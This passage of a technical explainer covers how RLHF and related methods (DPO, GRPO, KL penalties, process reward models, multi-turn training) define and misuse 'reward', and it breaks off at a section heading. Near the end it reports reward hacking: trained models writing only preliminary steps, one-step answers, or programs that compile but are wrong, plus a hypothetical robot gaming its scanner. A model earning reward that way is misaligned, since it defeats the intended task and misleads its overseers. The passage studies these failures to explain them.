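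A constant added to every reward is harder to detect. It adds the same amount to the partial returns of two segments of equal length, so it cancels in the difference, whether or not people make mistakes when comparing them. Yet in episodes of varying length, the constant can change the best policy, as it did in the running example. The discount factor is also impossible to recover if every segment lasts one step, because each partial return is then a single undiscounted reward whatever γ is.

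Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices avoid all three problems. The segments that nothing beats are those with zero regret, which contain only best actions. A complete set of comparisons therefore identifies the best policies, even if people make no mistakes and the program isn't given γ. The proof requires every possible pair of segments to appear infinitely often. The researchers also tested finite samples on 100 random grids, using each model to simulate choices and then to learn from them. The regret model more often led to near-optimal policies at every sample size, including small ones.

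### What people chose

To find out which model describes real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The rewards, described to participants as dollars, were +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each move gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and some squares had a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. Participants learned these rules by driving the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

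The researchers dropped participants who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice the person made. Neither model predicted individual choices well, but the regret model reduced the loss relative to guessing by about 1.7 times as much as the partial return model did.

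A second test used only pairs with the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, people still tended to prefer the segment that led to a more valuable state, which partial return can't explain.

The researchers then learned a reward function from the choices under each model, calculated the best policy for it and scored that policy by the true rewards. With 181 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were nearly always slightly better. With about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

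After a first round of comparisons, the partial return model's policies did worse than random ones, so the researchers collected a second round solely to improve its performance. The study's larger limitation is that the van's moves involved no chance. The results are evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but they don't show whether people would still favor a good decision that had an unlucky result.

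### Asking people to judge in a particular way

If people don't judge segments as the program assumes, a designer can also try to change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of the two, and a third group answered a differently worded question. The table shows whether each change brought choices significantly closer to the intended model than those of a control group.

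| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new task | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no |

The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The other two groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". Most of the changes also led to better learned reward functions. One exception was teaching people to calculate partial returns, which changed their choices as intended, but the program learned comparatively poorly from those choices.

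Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the new task. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices in that task already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return. This better fit supports the 2022 result, though the groups were small and several researchers worked on both studies.

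In a further experiment, the researchers introduced chance by adding tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so regret and the change in expected return were no longer equivalent. They asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to move the group's choices towards the change in expected return. That shift was not significant, but the same group's choices moved significantly towards regret. The wording of a question can therefore affect what the comparisons measure in ways its designer didn't intend.

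### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why programs built on partial return have worked so well if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up a number g(s, a) over each segment and apply the logistic function to the difference between the totals. In the partial-return model g is the reward, while in the regret model it is the advantage under the best policy, written A\*. The fitting program is the same for both, so if people judge by regret, it learns an estimate of A\* that the designer mistakes for a reward function.

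To use A\* correctly, an agent picks the action with the highest number in each state. In the running example without discounting, A\* is −4 for taking and 0 for waiting in Near, and 0 for taking and −3 for waiting in Far. The agent therefore waits in Near and takes in Far, which is correct, and it needs no reinforcement learning to do so.

A designer who mistakes these numbers for rewards will train an agent to maximise their sum. With the exact A\*, this leads to the same policy, as does shaping with the best policy's values. The highest number in every state is 0, so the best possible total is also 0, and the agent can get it only by choosing a best action every time. The discount factor makes no difference because the best possible future total is 0 from every state.

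Errors in the estimate, especially the undetectable constant, cause the trouble. Suppose the program learns A\* + c. Choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state still works for any c, because c is the same for every action. But an agent that maximises the sum will wrongly wait in Far if c is above 1.5 and wrongly take in Near if c is below −2. These are the same limits as for a constant added to the true rewards.

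In the grid with −1 per step, A\* is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Adding c = 1.1 changes these to 1.1 and −0.9, so stepping away and back earns 0.2. Without discounting, an agent that adds up these numbers will go back and forth forever, although the people who made the comparisons preferred every step towards the goal. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going.

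The remedy is to let segments continue into the terminal state, where each further step counts as 0. A segment in which the agent moves from Far to End and then spends two steps there totals c, while three steps of waiting total −3 + 3c. The difference now depends on c, so the program predicts people's choices badly when c is wrong and can correct it. In the experiments, this change moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

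Knox and colleagues tested both uses of the learned function on 90 small grids with simulated regret-based choices. Maximising the sum performed the same as picking the action with the highest number in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the highest total around any loop correctly predicted which would do better. In another test, agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

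The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these grids, which may explain much of the success of partial-return programs. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the learned numbers often contain an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode. A designer who suspects that people judge by regret has little reason to risk the mistake, since picking the action with the highest number is also simpler.

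### Mistaking value for reward

The mistake is more serious if the program learns the value of each state instead of the advantage of each action. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) assume that people judge a segment by its partial return plus the value of the state it reaches. The program explains their choices with a reward that depends only on the state. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, that state's reward cancels, and only the values of the next states can explain the choice. With enough such comparisons, the program learns V\* up to a constant.

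Their example has three states, like those of an agent running a small shop. The agent waits 15 steps on average for an order, with no reward. Packing the order gives a reward of -1 and delivering it gives 20, after which the agent waits again. While packing, it can either deliver next or keep packing. The best policy earns 19 per cycle of 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step.

Relative to waiting, the value of packing is about 16.8 and the value of delivering is about 18.9. If these values are used as rewards, a full cycle earns (16.8 + 18.9)/17 ≈ 2.1 per step, while packing forever earns 16.8 per step. The agent therefore packs forever and loses 1 per step under the original reward, which is the worst possible result.

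A small error in the reward function can also keep the agent from ever delivering anything. If orders take 100 steps to arrive, and the only error is that packing earns 1 instead of −1, packing forever earns 1 per step, while repeating the full cycle earns an average of 21/102 ≈ 0.21 per step.

Advantages don't cause this problem because they measure the change in value. An agent that keeps packing makes no progress, so its advantage is negative, whereas V\* used as a reward is high at every step the agent stays close to a delivery. Marklund and colleagues note that longer segments would produce a mixture of reward and value rather than pure value, and that their exact definition of such a mixture is probably too strict for real cases. The example therefore shows how bad the outcome can be but doesn't measure how often it happens.

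### Language models and direct preference optimisation

For language models, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives to the first model's responses.

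If the task ends with the response, comparisons of two responses to the same prompt can't distinguish partial return from regret. Adding a token (a word or part of a word) involves no chance in the environment, and nothing follows the response, so regret is the prompt's value minus the response's return. The prompt's value is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses whole trajectories in its simulated comparisons, to avoid relying on the partial return model for segments.

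Whether the scores are rewards or advantages also matters in a conversation, where the user's next message depends partly on the response and partly on chance. Developers often treat each response as a separate one-step task, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Knox and colleagues see no justification for this if the scores are rewards. If the scores are advantages, picking the response with the highest score is right for any γ.

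Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the same objective as ordinary RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E[r(x, y)] − β E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the reference model's policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

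π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the logistic model. DPO can therefore replace the reward with the log ratio and train the language model directly on people's choices. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" for this reason.

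Suppose there are two possible responses and β = 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.458 |

The difference is 0.693, so the model predicts that people will choose A two times out of three. Rewards of 1 for A and 0.307 for B would produce this policy, but so would 11 and 10.307. The log ratio alone can't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, or whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

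The missing term, β ln Z(x), is the highest value the objective can reach for that prompt. The log ratio is therefore the reward minus the prompt's value, which makes it an advantage even when the whole response counts as one action.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this to single tokens. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. With V\* including the penalty, they show that

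β ln(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

The right-hand side is an advantage. It also equals the reward plus a shaping reward with V\* as the potential, so its sum over a response is again the total reward minus the prompt's value. Q appears in the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the policy alone doesn't determine Q.

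A token's log ratio therefore reflects how much the token changed how well the whole response was likely to turn out, as well as any reward for the token itself. To illustrate this, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the DPO-trained model's token scores, although the model was trained only on people's comparisons of whole summaries. This is one hand-picked example, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative.

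The algebra also doesn't guarantee that DPO produces accurate scores for responses unlike those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues cite strong results for DPO models in judging reasoning tasks, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) seems more critical, judging by its title.

Calling the log ratio a "reward" can also make normal training look like failure. The log ratio's average over the reference model's responses starts at 0 and must become negative as the trained model moves away from the reference. In the table, the average is 0.5 × 0.235 − 0.5 × 0.458 ≈ −0.11, although the model has learned to prefer A. Developers often train the reference model on the responses people chose, in which case even those responses' average "reward" should fall during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a model trained to summarise posts, while the gap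 in "reward" between chosen and rejected responses grew.

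## What "reward" names in language-model training

Developers of language models call several quantities "reward", including DPO's log ratio. Some apply to a single step, as rewards do in the rest of reinforcement learning, but others are returns or advantages. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, complains that notation in this area is inconsistent and that one name can stand for different concepts. To tell these quantities apart, we first need to know what counts as a step.

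### Tokens or answers as actions

In the token-level framing, familiar from the analysis of DPO, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) describes PPO this way. In the answer-level framing, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this framing to define its objective, and Lambert treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode.

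Treating each token as a step usually gives the same return as treating the whole answer as one step, because the program scores only the finished answer and sets γ = 1. Every token before the last has a reward of 0, so the return from any token onward equals the final score. When the whole answer is one step, its reward and return also equal that score.

If the discount factor γ were below 1, treating each token as an action would give a different return from treating the whole response as one action. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer scored 1 has a return from its first token of 0.37 if it is 100 tokens long, but only about 0.00004 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Lambert explains that developers use γ = 1 so that the algorithm treats all the tokens as parts of the same action.

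The token-level and answer-level framings can still assign credit differently. Suppose an error at token 40 ruins a 200-token answer. A token-level critic could learn that the value of the text drops there and give token 40 a large negative advantage. An answer-level method gives all 200 tokens the same negative number, including the 39 correct tokens before the error.

Prompts play the part of start states. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a prompt x is the probability p(x) that the model answers it correctly, and

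J = Σ μ(x) p(x),

where μ(x) is the share of training prompts that are x. A model that solves 90% of arithmetic problems and 30% of geometry problems has J = 0.78 if four prompts in five are arithmetic, and J = 0.6 if half of them are. A curve of "average reward" can therefore fall during training because the prompts changed, even if the model didn't. J also describes the training prompts, which may differ from the questions that users ask.

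### One answer, several rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a math question and two are correct. The table shows numbers that a program might assign to one of the correct answers, any of which can be called a "reward".

| Quantity | Example | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.7 | Reward for the whole answer, estimated from human comparisons |
| Verifier's result | 1 | Reward for the whole answer, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail |
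| Score less a penalty for drifting from a reference model | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | Return, if the program charges the penalty token by token |
| Step scores | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | Judgements of single steps, which may or may not make sense as rewards |
| Group-normalised score | 1.73 | Estimated advantage, divided by the spread of the scores |

The first two are both scores for a finished answer, but a reward model stands in for something the program can't observe. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the reward model's score from the "ground truth" reward in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be very slow.

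A reward model's accuracy ignores the distance between its scores. If the model gives 0.51 to every good answer and 0.50 to every bad one, it ranks them perfectly, but the expected reward J hardly changes when the language model switches from bad answers to good ones. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as long.

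The variance also depends on the language model, because only the answers it is likely to write count. A reward model can therefore work well for training one language model and poorly for training another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model's scores sometimes worked better than training on the ground truth, because the scores were more spread out. The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, so the wider spread was not just a difference in units.

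### Group normalisation

PPO's critic is an expensive addition when the policy is a large language model. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and it became popular after the release of the company's R1 model in early 2025. For each prompt, the program samples a group of G answers, scores them and calculates

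A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The mean is an estimate of the prompt's value, so r_i minus the mean is an estimated advantage. The division then puts the advantages for every prompt on the same scale.

With pass-or-fail scores, the mean is the share of correct answers, p̂, and the standard deviation is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Li and colleagues show that a correct answer therefore gets √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and a wrong one gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)).

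| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The verifier gives every correct answer the same reward of 1, but the number that multiplies the update ranges from 0 to 2.65. In each row the advantages add up to zero, so their average can't show whether the model is improving. A prompt that the model always fails teaches it nothing, and neither does one that it always solves. (In those two cases the standard deviation is 0, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

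The group mean includes the answer's own score, which introduces a small error. If m is the mean of the other G − 1 scores, then r_i minus the group mean equals (r_i − m)(G − 1)/G. Before the division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for groups of eight, without changing its direction.

Larger groups give better estimates of a prompt's value, but with a fixed number of answers per update they leave room for fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a simplified GRPO that uses m as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With N answers per update, the expected squared error of the gradient is

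c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, while c₂ and c₃ measure variation between answers to the same prompt. The error is smallest at G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁), so groups of eight are best when c₃ is 49 times c₁. The ratio changes between datasets and during training. Gong and colleagues report that models trained with group sizes based on estimates of this ratio consistently did better than those trained with fixed sizes.

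### The objective that the weights imply

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the new objective for pass-or-fail scores.

Take one prompt with success probability p, and let R be 1 for a correct answer y and 0 for a wrong one. By the same step as in the policy gradient, the average of R ∇ ln π(y | x) is ∇p. The average of ∇ ln π(y | x) alone is 0, so subtracting a constant from R changes nothing. In a very large group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average update is therefore

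E[(R − p) ∇ ln π(y | x)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The function 2·arcsin(√p) has this gradient, because its derivative is 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO with large groups therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, not the average of p. The derivation leaves out GRPO's limit on how far one update may change the policy and any penalty for drifting from a reference model.

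Davis and Recht's general result covers any method that weights an answer by whether it is correct and by how many other answers in its group are correct. Let M be the group size and S the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. A correct answer gets the weight b_S and a wrong one a_S. If S = s, the average update is b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p. Averaging over s gives h′(p) ∇p, with

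h′(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) Pr(S = s), with the sum running from s = 0 to M − 1.

This is the gradient of a function h(p), which increases with p as long as correct answers get higher weights than wrong ones. If correct answers get weight 1 and wrong ones get 0, then h(p) = p. If training uses only the correct answers, with weights that sum to 1 for each prompt, h(p) is close to ln p.

In GRPO with groups of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 if exactly one answer is correct, and both are 0 otherwise. Then b₀ − a₀ = 1 − 0 and b₁ − a₁ = 0 − (−1), so h′(p) = 1 and the objective is p. The same advantage formula therefore corresponds to different objectives at different group sizes.

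### Success in any of k attempts

Sometimes one correct answer among several is enough, for instance when a program can test them all and keep one that works. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since this is a polynomial in p, Davis and Recht's recipe gives weights that maximise it exactly, if k is no larger than the group. For k = M = 8, the derivative is 8(1 − p)⁷, so b₀ − a₀ must be 8 and all the other differences 0. A correct answer then gets a weight of 8 if the other seven failed, and 0 otherwise.

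The table compares h′(p), the importance that each objective attaches to raising the success probability of a prompt.

| p | Objective p | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups | Objective ln p | Any of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.61 | 10.05 | 100 | 7.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.86 | 2 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.11 | less than 0.001 |

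The effect is similar to changing the start-state distribution. Compared with the objective p, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails and to prompts that it almost always solves. The any-of-8 objective gives almost no weight to a prompt once the model solves it half the time.

These differences can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Model A solves each with probability 0.5, while Model B always solves the first and solves the second with probability 0.2.

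| Average over the two prompts | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 2·arcsin(√p) | 1.57 | 2.03 | B |
| ln p | −0.69 | −0.80 | A |
| Any of 8 attempts | 0.996 | 0.916 | A |

A reversal of this kind appears in *Kevin* (2025), in which Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. They ran each model 16 times per task, with eight rounds of revision in each run, and counted a run as correct if it produced at least one correct program. The open model QwQ-32B had at least one correct run on 56% of tasks, compared with 38% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaged over single runs, o4-mini did better, with 22% correct compared with 11% for QwQ-32B. The word "correctness" could refer to either measure.

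Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. With a single prompt, every increasing h has the same best policy. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach p = 1 on all of them under any increasing h, so the choice would affect only the course of training. This argument is weaker for real models, which can't solve every prompt and have to share parameters between prompts. Davis and Recht accept that the best h depends on the context and that the effects of the choice are hard to predict.

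Changes to the advantage formula can therefore change the objective without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues, for example, propose a correction to GRPO's baseline that reduces the noise in the gradient by 25–35%. They also omit the division by the standard deviation, which they found worked poorly with the correction. Some of the difference from ordinary GRPO may then come from an objective closer to p rather than from the reduction in noise.

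### The KL penalty, in the reward or in the loss

The penalty in the objective that RLHF and DPO share is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is usually the model from which training started:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

with the average taken over answers from the trained model π. A program can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss, the function that it differentiates to update the model.

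If the reward includes the penalty, each token receives −β times its own log ratio, and the last token also receives the score. Suppose β = 0.1, the score is 1 and an answer's three tokens have log ratios of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The rewards are −0.05, −0.1 and 0.95, and the returns from each token onward are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95. The score no longer equals the return from the first token, so the value logged as "reward" for this answer could be either 1 or 0.8.

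A penalty applied to each token also tends to grow with the length of the answer. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a model's output into attempts at a solution and decisions about whether to stop or try again. They count one penalty term for each token in an attempt, which may have hundreds, but only one for a whole decision. If every term has a log ratio of 0.02, a 300-token attempt adds 6 to the total and a decision adds 0.02. They argue that the penalty therefore restrains how the model writes solutions much more than how it decides when to stop.

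Zhao and colleagues list GRPO among the methods that put the penalty in the reward. However, Baronio and colleagues write the GRPO objective with the penalty subtracted separately, after the advantages, which places it in the loss. Subtracting β times the divergence gives the same objective either way, but the two placements can lead to different gradients, as Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

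The divergence is an average of log ratios over the model's own answers, so changing the model changes both the log ratios and how often each answer occurs. When the penalty is in the reward, the policy gradient multiplies each log ratio by ∇ ln π(y | x), which accounts for the changing frequencies. The rest of the divergence's gradient, the average change in the log ratios themselves, is zero. When the penalty is in the loss, a program usually samples some answers and differentiates their log ratios directly. This gives only the part that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't limit how far the model moves.

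Many programs instead use a less noisy estimate of the divergence, ln(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1. The added terms average 0, so this estimate is also correct on average. But its derivative averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which is the divergence with the two models swapped.

The size of the error depends on how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the slope of the penalty with respect to the trained model's probability of A.

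| Probability of A | Correct slope | Differentiating the log ratio | Differentiating the less noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 49.5 |

The wrong slope also leads to a different policy. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 1 for A and 0.307 for B, the correct penalty gives A a probability of 0.8, as in the DPO example, while the swapped penalty gives A about 0.76.

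Tang and Munos say these mistakes might affect several open-source projects. They name TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used training libraries, and the published pseudocode for GRPO. To see how much the mistakes matter, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The model stayed close to its reference, and the swapped penalty worked about as well as the correct one. Differentiating the plain log ratio gave the worst trade-off between score and divergence.

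The result was different when they trained a model of the same size to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, where the initial divergence was large. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the swapped one barely reduced it. They expect the difference to matter in long training runs too, but did not test this.

Another mistake they describe is confusing a reward with a return. Many programs calculate the penalty's gradient separately for each token and add up the results. This penalizes each token for its own log ratio but not for those of later tokens, although an early token can steer the rest of the answer away from the reference. The correct weight for a token is the sum of log ratios from that token onward, which is a return. In the imitation experiment, using this sum reduced the divergence faster.

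Some developers avoid these problems by dropping the penalty. Baronio and colleagues set its coefficient to 0 so that their model could move freely away from its starting point.

### Scores for steps

A single score at the end of a long answer gives little information about which parts were good. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, such as each line of a calculation. If the program treats these scores as rewards, it adds them up, so adding steps can raise an answer's return. Twelve steps scored 0.5 each have a return of 6, which is higher than the 4.5 from five steps scored 0.9 each.

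*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) blames the summing of step scores for the failure of many attempts to train with them. In one of the paper's training examples, a model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then a six-step solution with mistakes. The thinking steps had high scores, so summation made them more likely and the flawed solution steps less likely. The model learned to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem.

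They instead value an answer by its lowest-scoring step. Researchers already do this when they use step scores to choose the best of several finished answers, so the training objective now matches that use. If step w has the lowest score, the return from any step up to and including w is that score, and the return from any later step is 0. In the following example, the second of three steps contains an error.

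| Step | Score | Sum from this step onward | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 (error) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With summation, the first step has a positive return even though it leads to a wrong answer. The minimum penalizes the steps up to and including the error and neither rewards nor penalizes the last step. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by giving lower scores larger weights and summing the weighted scores, which leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

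They tested this on three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Summing the rewards made training collapse at the start. Using their minimum instead gave about the same accuracy on mathematics problems as training with a verifier, in 30% as many steps. The best model, which also used verifier results for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

The minimum can favor short answers, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. Besides thinking without solving, Cheng and colleagues saw models exploit the scores with answers of only one step or none, and they changed the baseline to prevent the one-step answers. Training could also collapse within five updates when the verifier accepted long, repetitive answers as correct.

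The title *Stop Summation* overstates the evidence. An expected sum can express the worst-step objective if the reward for a step is the amount by which it changes the lowest score so far. The rewards in the example would then be 1, −2 and 0, which add up to −1. This doesn't require a larger state, because the state already contains the whole answer up to that point. The mistake is to add up judgements of how good each step is, as the grid's designer did by rewarding every step towards the goal.

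### Several turns

When a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, the score of one attempt doesn't measure the whole episode. Baronio and colleagues had to decide how much credit an early attempt should get for a later success. In their setup, an incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed-up, which is the running time of a standard implementation divided by the program's own.

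Suppose the first attempt fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at 1.2 times the standard speed. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.5. The table shows the credit for each turn under the methods that Baronio and colleagues considered.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turn's own score | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Best score of the whole run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
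| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The first method gives the failed attempt no credit for leading to the later ones, and the second doesn't account for how much each turn contributed. Of the other four, the discounted sum with γ = 0.4 did best when the model had eight turns, although its first attempts were worse. With fewer turns, the discounted maximum with γ = 0.8 did better. The comparison covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that 0.4 would work well for other kinds.

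Baronio and colleagues call the discounted sum the "reward" of a turn, but it is a return. They normalise these returns across all the turns of all the runs for a task, which gives 64 returns per task in the final training run. In GRPO with single answers, all members of a group start from the same prompt. Here, a first attempt and a fourth attempt start from different states with different values, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't give the advantage in either state.

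For the reported score, Baronio and colleagues instead judge each run by its fastest correct program, without discounting, and take the best of 16 runs. By this measure, their model averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for a version trained on single attempts. Averaged over single runs, the two models scored 0.40 and 0.35, so training on several turns had a much smaller advantage.

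They also tried rewarding programs that merely compiled or ran. The model then learned to produce programs that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, another case of a model learning to earn step-by-step rewards instead of achieving the intended goal.

### Reinforcement learning "in name only"

If an answer is one action and its score is the only reward, little of the Markov decision process is left. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual token-level description doesn't change this, because the state is just the prompt plus the earlier actions, and the program spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit, a one-step task. The paper concludes that GRPO reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning that repeatedly samples answers from the model, filters them by outcome and trains the model on the results.

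It adds that the same assumptions encourage longer answers, which people may mistake for deeper thinking. The GRPO objective, for example, can encourage length because it divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Cheng and colleagues avoid a similar bias in their baseline by dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

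Parts of this objection are hard to dispute. Lambert also says that training language models from human feedback is very different from traditional reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht show that the updates look like supervised learning, except that the model generates its own examples. They point out that no algorithm of this kind can make progress on questions the model never answers correctly. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the two kinds of training changed models' parameters in nearly the same way, and infers that they are effectively equivalent.

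But similar changes in parameters don't guarantee similar behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models fine-tuned on examples of self-correction fixed only 3–5% of their wrong answers, however many corrections the training data contained. Models trained by reinforcement learning changed wrong answers and kept right ones more reliably. This is evidence that reinforcement learning is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. It is weaker evidence against the objection's more precise claim, which compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers.

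Davis and Recht's analysis is more relevant to that claim. Training only on correct answers maximises roughly ln p, while GRPO with large groups maximises 2·arcsin(√p), and Models A and B show that such objectives can rank two models differently. The methods are distinct members of one family. Whether to call that family reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition, since bandit problems have always been part of the field.

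The objection is weakest for models that act over several turns. When Baronio and colleagues' model submits a program, the next state includes error messages and running times that the model didn't write. An early attempt can score 0 and still be worth making, so a submitted program again needs a return distinct from its reward.

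## Reward as a training signal and as a goal of the trained system

A training program can maximise expected return without producing a system whose goal is reward. In the running example, training makes the agent wait in Near because waiting has the higher average return there. The finished policy is a small table of probabilities. Its only input is the state, so the agent would still wait in Near if someone disconnected the reward after training.

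A trained system that can make predictions and plans could in principle aim at reward. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward whenever a scanner registers a parcel on the right shelf. The robot could shelve a parcel while the scanner is off and get no reward, or it could get rewards without shelving anything by passing one parcel in front of the scanner repeatedly. The robot pursues reward, in the sense used here, if it reliably chooses triggering the scanner over shelving parcels.

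### Why reward might not become the goal

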